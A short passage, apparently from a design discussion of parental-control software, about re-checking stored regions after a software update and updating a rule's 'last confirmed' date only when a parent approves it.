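Parents are unlikely to expect the last of these events, because they haven't changed anything themselves. After an update, the software can redraw every stored region and prompt parents only about those that have moved or shrunk noticeably.

The "last confirmed" date should change only when a parent reviews and approves the rule, not when three months pass without a complaint.
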